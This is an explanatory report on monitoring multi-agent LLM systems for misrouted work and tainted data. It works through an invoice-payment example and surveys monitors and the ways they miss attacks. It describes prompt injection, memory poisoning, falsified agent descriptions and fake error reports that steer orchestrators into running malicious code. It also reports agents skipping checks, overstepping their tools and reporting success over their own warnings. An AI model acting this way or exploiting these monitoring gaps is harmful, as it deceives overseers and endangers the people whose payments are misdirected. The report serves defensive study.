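# Detecting anomalous routing and tainted data in multi-agent systems

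## What are anomalous routing and tainted data?

Anomalous routing and tainted data are two kinds of failure in multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share the work on one task. An agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) joined to software that lets it call tools, keep notes and exchange messages. In many of these systems, an orchestrator agent splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents (sub-agents) and combines their results. Anomalous routing means that work takes a route the task does not call for, by reaching a wrong recipient, missing a check or making an extra stop. Tainted data is a false or manipulated result that a sub-agent passes on in a normal-looking form. Either failure can come from an attacker or an ordinary mistake, which is a large part of why detection is hard.

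Each transfer of work or results between two agents is a hand-off, and the sequence of hand-offs is the route. Some developers define hand-offs more narrowly. OpenAI's guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the term when a specialist agent takes control of the conversation, but not when a manager calls specialists as tools and keeps control of the reply. This report counts both as hand-offs because work passes between agents in both cases.

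The execution trace records a run's hand-offs, messages, tool calls, memory access and results in order. Sub-agents usually have no record this complete. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agents under an orchestrator generally do not see the full task. A sub-agent that receives an odd request therefore has little information with which to recognize it as odd.

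### Three layouts

How much anyone can know in advance about the right route depends on the agents' layout. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring multi-agent systems as they run, compares three layouts.

In a fixed sequence, agents run in an order the designer chose. Every run follows the same path, so a missing or extra step stands out. If the result changes unexpectedly, the fault probably lies with the agent that ran last or the one just before it. But a fixed order doesn't keep errors out of the messages, and small errors can build up from stage to stage. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of forecasting agents, describes a case in which later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence.

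A central orchestrator chooses the route during the run. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, describes an orchestrator that analyses the request, draws up a plan, assigns each step to the most suitable agent and tracks progress. A monitor has to work out what the task required, because the route can legitimately differ between runs and so can't just be matched against a stored path. The orchestrator is also a single point of failure and, as He and colleagues note, one bad decision there can spread through the system even if every sub-agent follows its own specification.

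The third layout gives the orchestrator a shared record, often called a ledger, that holds tasks, plans and intermediate results. The ledger in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, has four fields: an identifier, a description of the task, the agent responsible and the current status. A ledger keeps agents working to the same plan, but false data can also persist in it. One misleading entry can distort decisions several rounds later, even if no anomaly was visible when an agent wrote it.

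How a compromised agent can affect the ledger depends on who can write to it. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes a general-purpose system in which an orchestrator directs four other agents and uses a ledger to plan. He and colleagues model that ledger as a memory open to all the agents. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), which has a similar design, the orchestrator generates the progress ledger each round. A compromised sub-agent can then affect the ledger only through what it reports, but a compromised orchestrator writes the record of its own actions.

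All three layouts are in ordinary use. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that its agent framework had stable versions of several patterns, including a sequential one and one where a manager agent checks a progress ledger each round.

### An invoice system

For example, a company might use a central orchestrator and five other agents to pay its invoices. The invoice reader extracts the supplier, the amount and the currency from each document. The supplier-record agent looks the supplier up in the company's register and returns the bank account on file. The risk agent looks for signs of fraud, and the payment agent sends the money. The fifth agent, which another company runs, converts currency and is needed only for foreign invoices.

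This division of labour is realistic. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, handling exceptions, matching invoices to purchase orders and spotting fraud across a supplier's invoices. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) covers the payment itself, with supervisor agents, routing agents and structured hand-offs between them.

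Here is a clean trace for a domestic invoice of £4,200 from a supplier called Northgate Paper. For brevity it contains only the hand-offs.

| Step | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Invoice reader | Invoice 1187, as a scan |
| 2 | Invoice reader | Orchestrator | Northgate Paper, £4,200, pounds |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Supplier-record agent | Request for Northgate's account |
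| 4 | Supplier-record agent | Orchestrator | Supplier active, account ending 7731 |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Risk agent | Supplier, amount and account |
| 6 | Risk agent | Orchestrator | Low risk |
| 7 | Orchestrator | Payment agent | Pay £4,200 to account ending 7731 |
| 8 | Payment agent | Orchestrator | Payment sent |

The orchestrator then reports to the user that it has paid invoice 1187.

**Attack A** is anomalous routing by a compromised orchestrator. In one version, the orchestrator goes from step 2 straight to step 5 and supplies an account number that no supplier check has confirmed. In another, it follows all eight steps but also sends the invoice to the currency converter after step 2 and waits for a reply. The invoice is already in pounds, so it needs no conversion. Sending it lets an outside company see the invoice, and that company could then return a different amount.

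Either version can be legitimate. An invoice in euros should go to the converter, and some checks can be skipped for good reason. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a nine-stage invoice pipeline in which, once a check has led to a rejection, the software skips the remaining checks and goes directly to the output. A route is anomalous when it doesn't match the task, so a monitor needs information about both.

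**Attack B** is tainted data from a compromised supplier-record agent. All eight hand-offs occur in the right order and between the right agents. The only wrong value in the trace is the account number at step 4, which ends in 2094 instead of 7731. It has the right length and is in the right field, and the risk and payment agents use it as they would any other.

A fuller trace would also include the supplier-record agent's lookup in the register. If the register returned 7731 and the agent reported 2094, someone could detect the substitution by comparing the two entries. But the trace would show no mismatch if the lookup tool itself returned 2094, or if a vendor runs the agent and the trace includes only its replies. In a system with a shared record, the wrong number might well stay on file for Northgate's next invoice.

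False data is different from data of untrusted origin, and the example has both. The converter's exchange rates come from a source outside the company's control, so their origin is untrusted even when every rate is correct. The account ending in 2094 was false data, although it came from an agent the company trusted.

### How an agent comes to misbehave

The best-known cause is injected instructions. An agent reads a document, web page or tool reply as data, and the model follows instructions contained in the text. The invoice reader is an obvious entry point because its job is to read documents written by outsiders. Kavathekar and colleagues also consider an attacker who alters an agent's system prompt and one who gives the agent a malicious tool. A corrupted register lookup would have the same effect as attack B, even if the supplier-record agent worked correctly.

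Tainted data can also enter through an agent's memory. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a paper about agents that search for mathematical proofs, cites an earlier demonstration that an attacker can plant a hidden trigger in an agent by poisoning its stored memory. The paper reports the same hazard in its own system, where the verifier had corrupted the memory without any attacker.

Reid and colleagues analyse only systems in which one organisation controls how every agent is set up and deployed. The currency converter is a third-party agent, so their analysis does not cover it. Its owner could turn hostile, or an intruder could take it over, and the company paying the invoices might be unable to inspect it.

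Anomalous routing and tainted data can also arise without an attacker. He et al. count both badly designed roles and permissions and the language model itself as sources of threats, because a model can invent a tool call or misread an instruction on its own. The resulting traces can look just like those left by an attack.

Skipped steps are the clearest case. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 annotated traces from runs without an attacker. In 56 of them (38.1%), agents skipped steps of their own plan. In one trace, an agent's first search failed, but it stated an answer anyway, and there is no record of steps 2 to 6 of the plan. Some of the traces come from a single agent working alone, so 38.1% is not a rate for orchestrators, but it still shows that a monitor can encounter many missing steps when there is no attack.

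*When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) offers further evidence from a three-agent system for reconciling invoices, similar to the invoice example. The researchers ran each of 14 language models through 1,980 synthetic test cases. The weakest model failed to start the required database query properly in 806 of the 990 text-only cases. The researchers then read 200 failures from three small models. In about 68% of them, the agent answered in prose without calling the tool, in one instance giving a specific payment amount and invoice number. About 32% were malformed calls. Even with no attacker involved, the lookup can be missing, as in attack A, and a plausible figure can take its place, as in attack B. GPT-4.1 and a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5 32B, made no errors of this kind. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the failure rates are probably a poor guide to what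 a strong model does now.

Work can also be misdirected without malice. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) catalogues failures among agents with separate owners, including choosing an agent because of how its description is worded and failing to re-check what another agent returns. An orchestrator could send a domestic invoice to the converter just because the converter's description sounded relevant. Once an error enters the system, other agents tend to build on it. Reid and colleagues observe that a language-model agent typically accepts flawed input from a peer as a valid premise, whereas a human colleague might question it.

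So an alarm can correctly flag a route or value without showing whether anyone intended harm. If an experiment counts only deliberate attacks as cases to catch, it will score an alarm about a supplier check skipped without ill intent as a false alarm, even though the company would surely want to know about it.

### What a monitor can have access to

A monitor may be a set of rules, a statistical model or another language model. Any monitor works from particular evidence, and the options differ a good deal in cost.

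The final answer takes the fewest resources to check. Here it is the orchestrator's report that it has paid invoice 1187, which could read the same after the clean run and after either attack. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record agent runs, makes the general point that even a correct final answer does not reveal which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified. A monitor can instead judge each message separately as it passes, such as the reply at step 4. Checking the final answer and checking single messages are both output monitoring.

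Trace monitoring evaluates the run as a whole. He and colleagues, for example, collect traces in near real time and turn them into a graph of agents, tools and the messages between them. Traces differ in what they record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a specification for logging what agents do, provides fields for the type of operation, the agent's name and any error. Recording the text of the model's input messages and the agent's standing instructions is opt-in. A company that leaves those options off could still see that the orchestrator had called the converter, but it might have no record of the account number.

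Outside records are sources that the suspected agents do not control, such as a separate copy of the supplier register, a bank's confirmation of who owns an account, or a phone call to Northgate. They are most useful when the route is normal and an investigator needs to check whether a value is true.

A monitor may also have access to a model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. These can contain information that never appears in a message. Access requires running the model or having an arrangement with whoever does, so a monitor normally can't read the activations of an outside service like the converter.

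### How to score a monitor

Suppose the company tests a monitor on 1,000 invoices and stages attacks on 100 of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacked cases that raise an alarm, here 80/100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that raise an alarm, here 45/900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80/125, or 0.64. Unlike the other two rates, precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If attacks were rarer and the monitor stayed the same, there would still be about 45 false alarms but fewer correct ones, so precision would fall.

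F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a monitor that raises an alarm on everything gets a low F1 when attacks are a small share of the test. F1 does not count the 855 clean invoices that raised no alarm. Like precision, it changes with the share of attacked cases, so F1 scores from tests with different shares are hard to compare.

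All of these figures assume a fixed threshold. Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean invoices. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids that choice. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random attacked case above a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three attacked invoices score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacked invoice scores higher in eight of the nine possible attacked-clean pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means perfect separation.

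AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no company would use. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore catch very different shares of attacks when each is set to flag only one clean invoice in a hundred.

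## How can a monitor tell that a task went to the wrong agent?

A monitor needs some description of the right route to recognize a wrong one. In the strictest methods, people list the permitted hand-offs before the system runs. Looser methods infer the right routes from past runs or let a language model decide whether a route is wrong. These methods require a company to know less in advance, but they produce alarms that are harder to interpret.

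### Declared routes

The simplest declaration is a graph in which each agent is a node and each arrow means one agent may hand work to another. The monitor looks up every hand-off and raises an alarm if the graph has no arrow for it. A lookup takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer. He et al. build a graph like this from the system's configuration before the first run. They add that real systems often fail to enforce who may call which tool, so the software may allow hand-offs the designer never intended.

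In the invoice system, this graph would catch very little. All five sub-agents exchange work through the orchestrator, so it needs an arrow to each of them, including the converter. The orchestrator can therefore skip the supplier check or detour to the converter without using a forbidden arrow. The graph would catch a supplier-record agent that contacted the payment agent directly, but that isn't attack A. He and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that designers write an extra policy to restrict the orchestrator in particular situations.

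A graph of stages is more useful than a graph of agents. Its nodes might be "invoice read", "supplier confirmed", "risk assessed" and "paid", with no arrow from "invoice read" to "risk assessed". An orchestrator that skipped the supplier check would then make a transition that isn't in the graph.

Before the agents start work, ControlValve uses a language model to generate a graph of permitted paths and a plain-language rule for each hand-off, stating when it is acceptable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) compares ControlValve to control-flow integrity, an established software defence that stops a program from jumping to places its code doesn't allow. The language model uses only trusted information at this stage, so instructions hidden in an invoice can't influence the graph or the rules.

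Once the agents are running, every action has to pass two checks. First, ordinary software rejects any action that isn't in the graph. Then a language model judges whether the action's content and circumstances satisfy the rule for its arrow.

Nobody knows an invoice's currency until the invoice reader has opened it, and by then the system has read untrusted text. The graph therefore has to include the converter branch for every invoice, and the judge has to rely on the rule on that arrow to decide whether a detour is allowed. If the rule is "only when the invoice is in a foreign currency", the judge should reject the detour for Northgate's invoice, which is in pounds, but it might accept the detour if the rule is "when conversion would be useful".

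Villa and colleagues say ControlValve's main weakness is loose rules, because a gap left at the planning stage stays open for the whole task. They compare its design with three others but give no detection rates. If the graph is too strict, the monitor blocks legitimate routes that the planning model didn't foresee, such as a second reading of a blurred scan. Generating the graph removes most of the manual work, but the company pays for a call to the judge at every step that passes the graph check.

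### Rules about order

A company may be unable to list every acceptable route and still know a few things that must never happen. One is a payment before a supplier check. Temporal logic is a notation for rules like this. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G *p* means that *p* holds at every step from now on, and F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later step. The supplier rule is

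(¬pay) W check

where ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". The formula is true if no payment occurs before the first supplier check. It is also true if no check ever occurs, as long as no payment does either. That second case covers an unreadable invoice that the system rejects at the start.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) builds a rule language on this logic for the tool calls of language-model agents. It has a ready-made condition, Before(*a*, *b*), which is true when the first call to *a* precedes the first call to *b*, and false if either call never happens. Writing the supplier rule as Before(check, pay) is an easy mistake, and it would cause a false alarm for every invoice that the company checked and then declined to pay.

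The order rule also has a gap, because a lookup of a different supplier would satisfy it. AgentLTL's rules can refer to the data in a call as well as its name, so the company could also require that every account number that receives a payment has appeared in an earlier reply from the supplier-record agent. This would catch an orchestrator that skips the check and supplies its own number, but not attack B, in which the supplier-record agent itself returns the wrong number. Another rule could forbid calls to the converter when the invoice reader has reported pounds.

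A monitor can apply these rules to a finished trace or during the run. During a run, it adds each proposed call to the trace so far and blocks the call if the result would break a rule in a way that later calls can't fix. For example, it blocks a payment with no earlier supplier check, because a later check can't satisfy the rule. A rule such as "every invoice must eventually go to the risk agent" can't fail until the run ends, because the call might still come. The monitor can only check such rules after the run, when the system may already have paid the invoice.

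For finished traces, AgentLTL also calculates a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

The score is more useful for comparing models than for raising alarms. If a company has ten equally weighted rules and a run breaks only the supplier rule, the run still scores 0.9. The company would do better to check the result for that rule.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 workflow patterns at five levels of difficulty. The tools did simple integer arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so a model couldn't guess the procedure from them. Each run had one agent and no attacker, but without enforcement of the ordering rules, the models passed only between 11% and 69% of the checks on the full order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of those checks.

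Those checks required the entire expected sequence, so a company with one rule about payments would probably see far fewer violations. Still, the result is a reason to avoid writing very detailed rules about order and treating each violation as a sign of attack.

Blocking also had mixed effects. When the software blocked a call and returned a warning, average compliance rose for five of the seven models, most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 0.60 to 0.87), and fell slightly for the other two, both strong models. In a stricter setting, where repeated violations ended the run, compliance fell below its level without enforcement for three models, which could no longer recover from their mistakes. The milder setting lets an agent override a block, which is reasonable for a confused agent but unsuitable for a compromised orchestrator.

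The checks take little compute and need no language model. Most of the work is in writing the rules, which Elkoussy and Perez expect domain experts to do. They warn that an expert can specify the procedure incorrectly, a fixed rule may not suit a task that legitimately changes midway, and stopping a transaction halfway can leave records inconsistent. Their rules also don't cover coordination between agents, so a company would have to write its own rules for hand-offs.

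### Routes learned from clean runs

If a company has many past runs that it trusts, software can learn the usual routes from them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) does this for a single agent's tool calls. It reads logs from a gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools. The logs record each tool's input, output and place in the order. The system doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning. The experiments didn't cover hand-offs between agents, but the same procedure could apply to an orchestrator that calls its sub-agents as tools.

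TraceAegis begins by assigning each tool to a level. Suppose the invoice company has two types of clean run:

- Domestic: reader, supplier record, risk, payment
- Foreign: reader, converter, supplier record, risk, payment

Each tool's provisional level is its earliest position in any run. The reader is at level 1. The supplier-record agent comes second in domestic runs and the converter comes second in foreign ones, so both are at level 2. The risk agent is at level 3 and the payment agent at level 4. The algorithm then goes through the runs repeatedly, lowering any level that is inconsistent with the tools around it, until nothing changes. In this example, the provisional levels are already final. TraceAegis treats tools at the same level as parallel steps whose order doesn't matter.

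The system then splits each run into stable units, short sequences that take one tool from each level. The domestic run is already a single unit. The foreign run becomes two, reader–converter–risk–payment and reader–supplier record–risk–payment. This split means the system doesn't need an example of every possible ordering of parallel steps to recognise them.

A language model then writes a rule for each unit, linking the conditions in the data to the action that followed. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. One run links knee pain to orthopaedics, and another links arm pain to the same department. Because both runs use the same sequence of tools, the model merges them into one rule in which either symptom can lead to orthopaedics.

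TraceAegis splits a new run into units in the same way, then applies a structural check, which raises an alarm if any unit has not appeared before. Otherwise, it applies a semantic check, in which a language model compares the data in the run with the learned conditions.

Detecting the two versions of attack A requires different checks. If the orchestrator skipped the supplier check on a domestic invoice, the structural check would catch it because the resulting unit, reader–risk–payment, appears in no clean run. The detour to the converter produces only units that do appear in clean runs, so the semantic check would have to detect that this invoice is in pounds, while all the earlier conversions involved foreign currency.

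The levels also discard some information. Every clean run in the example includes a supplier check, but TraceAegis puts that check and the currency conversion at the same level. If a foreign invoice went through conversion without a supplier check, its single unit would be reader–converter–risk–payment, which is familiar, so the structural check would pass it. An explicit rule about payments would catch the missing supplier check, which is a good reason to use both methods.

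Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis in two settings, a clinic that directs patients to departments and a company that processes purchase requests. Each setting had 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal behaviours, all generated for the study. Half of the abnormal behaviours followed new, malicious sequences, and the rest followed familiar sequences but had something wrong in the content, such as a patient with back pain being referred to psychiatry. The table shows how many abnormal behaviours TraceAegis caught with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, and how many DeepSeek-V3 caught as a judge without TraceAegis.

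| Setting | Type of anomaly | TraceAegis | DeepSeek-V3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | New sequence | 141 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| Clinic | Familiar sequence, wrong content | 148 of 150 | 113 of 150 |
| Purchasing | New sequence | 150 of 150 | 143 of 150 |
| Purchasing | Familiar sequence, wrong content | 130 of 150 | 84 of 150 |

The paper's introduction gives F1 scores of 0.93 for the clinic and 0.96 for purchasing, but its detailed results reverse them, with 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. DeepSeek-V3 alone scored about 0.85 and 0.84.

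In the purchasing setting, TraceAegis's structural check caught all 150 new sequences with each of the five models. The semantic check depended much more on the model. With Gemma-3-27B, a smaller one, TraceAegis caught only 64 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content. A company that had to use a small model could therefore trust the structural results more than the semantic ones.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. Without the levels, the language model merged visits to several departments into one muddled rule, and F1 in the clinic fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. Without the learned conditions, the scores fell only to about 0.91 and 0.89.

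The reported precision and accuracy imply roughly 10 false alarms in the clinic test and 21 in the purchasing test, each out of about 300 clean traces. Those are false-positive rates of about 3% and 7%. Half the test cases were abnormal, so precision would be much lower in a company where attacks are rare.

A separate test used an agent that a technology company runs to find software vulnerabilities. The company's security testers altered the agent's sequence of steps in an isolated environment, and TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences (94.3%). In one type of altered sequence, the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. This test is probably the best evidence for the method, because the workflow came from a real system. But Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm count for it, so it's unclear how often the method would also flag normal sequences.

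### Rare routes and surprisal

TraceAegis's structural check treats a unit that appeared once in the same way as one that appeared a thousand times. A monitor can use the difference by scoring each hand-off for how unusual it is. The standard measure is surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(*p*)

where *p* is the share of clean runs that took that step at that point. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the step is half as common. Suppose a company counts where its orchestrator sends work immediately after the invoice reader replies. These shares are invented.

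| Next agent | Share of clean invoices | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-record agent | 97% | 0.04 bits |
| Risk agent, with a valid reason to skip the supplier check | 2% | 5.6 bits |
| Invoice reader again, after a poor scan | 0.9% | 6.8 bits |
| Currency converter | 0.1% | 10 bits |

The detour to the converter scores 10 bits. Skipping the supplier check scores only 5.6 bits, because the company sometimes skips it for good reasons. An alarm threshold of 8 bits would catch the detour but miss the skipped check. Lowering the threshold to 5 bits would catch both, but would also flag 3% of clean invoices.

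A genuine foreign invoice also scores 10 bits, since the score is based only on how rarely invoices go to the converter. It therefore doesn't distinguish a misrouted domestic invoice from a correctly routed foreign one. To separate them, the model has to estimate the probability of each step given the invoice's currency. Suppose that 95% of foreign invoices go to the converter next and that the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a domestic invoice going there. Then the same hand-off scores 0.07 bits for an invoice in euros and 16.6 bits for Northgate's domestic invoice.

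A monitor can also score a whole run by adding up the surprisals along its route. But a long run can score high even if every step is ordinary, since about 227 steps of 0.04 bits each add up to as much as one visit to the converter. The monitor therefore has to adjust for length or also check the largest single surprisal.

Learning rare branches takes a lot of data. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) gives a way to calculate how much. If a branch occurs in a share *p* of runs, the probability that *n* runs will all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing the branch at least once, a company needs enough runs to bring that probability below 0.05. A branch with a 1% share takes about 298 runs, and the converter's 0.1% share would take about 3,000. Estimating that 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points would take roughly 15,000 runs, by the paper's formula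 for estimating a proportion. Adding more context, such as the supplier's country or the size of the invoice, would divide the data into smaller groups and require still more runs.

Clean runs can also contain misrouted tasks. Fournier and colleagues ran a three-agent calculator 290 times on the same formula. The manager agent was supposed to delegate the arithmetic, and the developers hadn't given it any tools, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools itself. Giving the manager an explicitly empty tool list did not completely stop this, but stricter written instructions did. A monitor trained on the original 290 runs would have treated the manager's breach as normal and might have flagged correct delegation as unusual.

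This was a toy system with one older model, so we can't infer much about how often the breach would happen in current products. The risk for learned monitors is more general. TraceAegis lets new runs add relationships between tools but not remove earlier ones, so one bad run in the training data could make a wrong route permanently acceptable. Someone has to compare the learned routes with what the designers intended. To help with this, Fournier and colleagues ask a language model to find the passage in the agents' instructions that accounts for each branch. A developer should investigate any branch that has no such passage.

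### Learning whether a route suits its task

Choosing the relevant context by hand, as with the currency, becomes difficult when a system handles many kinds of task. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network to learn how plans relate to tasks. The network was built for single agents' plans, but an orchestrator's route is also a series of steps meant to complete a task.

The system first turns the task description and each step into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. One part of the network compresses the task into 128 numbers. Another part reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original steps. Training combines two objectives:

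L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive term rewards the network for placing a task close to its own plan and far from other tasks' plans, which should help it detect a sensible plan for the wrong task. The reconstruction term penalises errors in rebuilding the plan's steps, which should help it detect a sequence that doesn't make sense. In a validation test, F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive term alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction term alone and 0.92 with both.

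Advani also tried simpler detectors that average the embeddings of all the steps. The best of them reached an F1 of 0.69. One wrong step changes the average little, especially in a long plan, and averaging discards the order of the steps.

Trajectory Guard scored F1s of 0.88 and 0.94 on two balanced test sets. It took about 32 milliseconds per plan on a GPU and 161 on a CPU. The language-model judges, which were inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, took between 557 and 735 milliseconds through their providers' APIs. The best judge had a slightly higher F1 on the combined sets, at 0.95 against Trajectory Guard's 0.92. The small network's main advantage is speed, which matters if a monitor has to approve each hand-off before it happens.

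GPT-5 created the anomalies in these two benchmarks by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into valid plans, such as a search for new apps in a task about a phone contract. These additions resemble the detour to the converter. GPT-5 did not remove any steps, so the F1 scores provide little information about skipped checks.

Advani also tested the system on two outside collections of failed runs, where it caught 86% and 92% of cases. One collection comes from multi-agent systems, which makes it more relevant to routing. Neither collection contains normal runs. A detector that always raised an alarm would have caught 100%, so these figures mean little without a false-positive rate from the same source.

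Trajectory Guard needs no written rules, but it needs thousands of valid examples (5,752 here) and some anomalies to set the threshold. It is weaker on long plans because it represents every plan, whatever its length, with 128 numbers. Its F1 is 0.96 for plans of two to five steps and 0.87 for those with more than ten. Its alarms are also difficult to explain. An investigator can see what went wrong from a broken rule about payments, but a high score from this network shows only that something looked unusual.

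### Checking agents, messages and paths together

He and colleagues' monitor, SentinelAgent, adds judgements about content to the graph of hand-offs, with separate checks for nodes, edges and paths. The node check tests whether each agent or tool is keeping to its role, so a payment agent that starts looking up supplier records would fail. The edge check examines messages and tool calls for problems such as hidden instructions or a changed task parameter. The system uses existing safety models for much of this work, along with fixed rules for permissions.

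The path check compares the run with a library of known attack paths to find sequences that are harmful as a whole even if each step seems acceptable. When it finds a match, SentinelAgent repeats the node and edge checks with a more sensitive threshold. If these find a problem, SentinelAgent issues a report that traces the path back to where the problem began. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person.

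During setup, a language model reads the agents' roles and tools and drafts a list of normal and suspicious behaviour. Security experts then correct the list and add risks specific to the company. He and colleagues check routes against an attack library because they expected too many false alarms from treating every route outside the predicted normal ones as a possible attack. The monitor can therefore miss a harmful path that isn't in the library, unless a node or an edge looks wrong. Expert time is a large part of the effort required, and the monitor relies partly on a language model, which can make mistakes or respond to manipulated text.

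The evidence for SentinelAgent is two case studies, which show that its checks can work together but don't measure how often they miss attacks or raise false alarms. In one, Magentic-One opened a file containing instructions to run harmful code, and the orchestrator passed the request to an agent that could execute it. SentinelAgent traced the sequence from the file to the execution. The other case study involved two attacks on an email assistant that sorts incoming messages, summarises the urgent ones and replies to routine ones. Both attacks used the same routes as ordinary replies, so SentinelAgent had to detect them from the content, including an unauthorised recipient and a request for more calendar information than the reply agent needed.

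All these methods depend on the agent system's own records of hand-offs and tool calls. But an agent might also run a program that opens a network connection without sending a corresponding message to another agent. *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, by Wei, Shen and colleagues, addresses this with MAScope, which combines agents' messages with operating system records of events such as programs starting, files changing and data leaving the machine. MAScope matches the two sets of records by time and by shared identifiers such as file names and network addresses.

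MAScope then checks the combined record against three policies: the actions must fit the user's request, sensitive data must not go anywhere unauthorised, and each agent must stay within its role. In the only case study, a web agent downloaded a document, a second agent used it to update a script, and a third ran the script, which sent a private access key to an outside server. Each hand-off was part of the plan, but MAScope found the attack by connecting the download to the changed script and then to the outgoing data.

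For the invoice company, this could expose an extra stop that the orchestrator's messages leave out, because the operating system would still record the connection to an outside address. The company would have to install monitoring software on every machine that runs an agent and define which data are sensitive and where they may go. Wei and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and report no error rates or measurements of the extra load. MAScope couldn't follow an invoice into the converter's systems, where the company has no access to the operating system's records.

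## Why can a redirected task still look normal?

An orchestrator can send work to the wrong agent without being compromised itself. It chooses sub-agents from their descriptions and plans its next step from their replies, and outsiders can falsify both. The resulting route may consist entirely of permitted hand-offs, and the task may still succeed. A monitor that checks only for forbidden hand-offs and failed tasks would then miss the redirection.

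### Descriptions that others write

Many orchestrators choose an agent by comparing the task with a short description of each candidate, and they can choose the wrong one even without an attacker. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) notes that a description may leave out something the agent can do, and that overlapping descriptions lead to wrong choices. If the invoice company described both its supplier-record agent and its risk agent as "checks suppliers", the orchestrator would have little basis for choosing between them.

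A third-party agent like the currency converter may come with an Agent Card, a file that gives the agent's name, skills and address. The card is part of the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard for communication between agents that Google released in 2025. The agent's owner writes the card and can sign it cryptographically. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a signature helps to establish who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but that the claims on a correctly signed card can still be false. For example, the converter's owner could validly sign a card that falsely lists validating domestic invoices as a skill.

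The researchers searched 36.1 million internet domains for cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people read them all and classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. One company's card included an instruction to recommend its agent above others, in the middle of ordinary marketing text. The labels are based only on the cards' text, because nobody tested how the agents behaved.

Nine language models then screened the same cards, and their results varied widely. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 129 benign cards. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged 23 of the 28 and only two benign cards. A company that connects to a few outside agents could have a person read every flagged card, so it could tolerate GPT-5.5's false alarms. An orchestrator that relied on Claude Haiku 4.5 while looking for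 new agents on its own would shut out many legitimate ones.

### False reports during a run

Messages can mislead an orchestrator after it has chosen the right agents. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov gave an early demonstration in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (March 2025). They distinguish the content an agent returns from the status reports and error messages that the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. In their tests, a file or web page imitated an error report. The agent that read it passed the fake report on, and the orchestrator then brought in an agent that could run code.

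The reading agent was honest and had done its job, but the report was false, and it came from an agent the orchestrator trusted. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted component uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

In the main web-based test, the attack's average success rate ranged from 45% to 64% across five system configurations, though the paper's breakdown by model implies higher averages for most of them. Older attacks, which planted instructions for a single agent, almost never worked on the same systems. The models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so we can infer little about current systems from these rates.

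In several of the failures, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the agent to run the code. A monitor that read only the status reports would have missed the warning.

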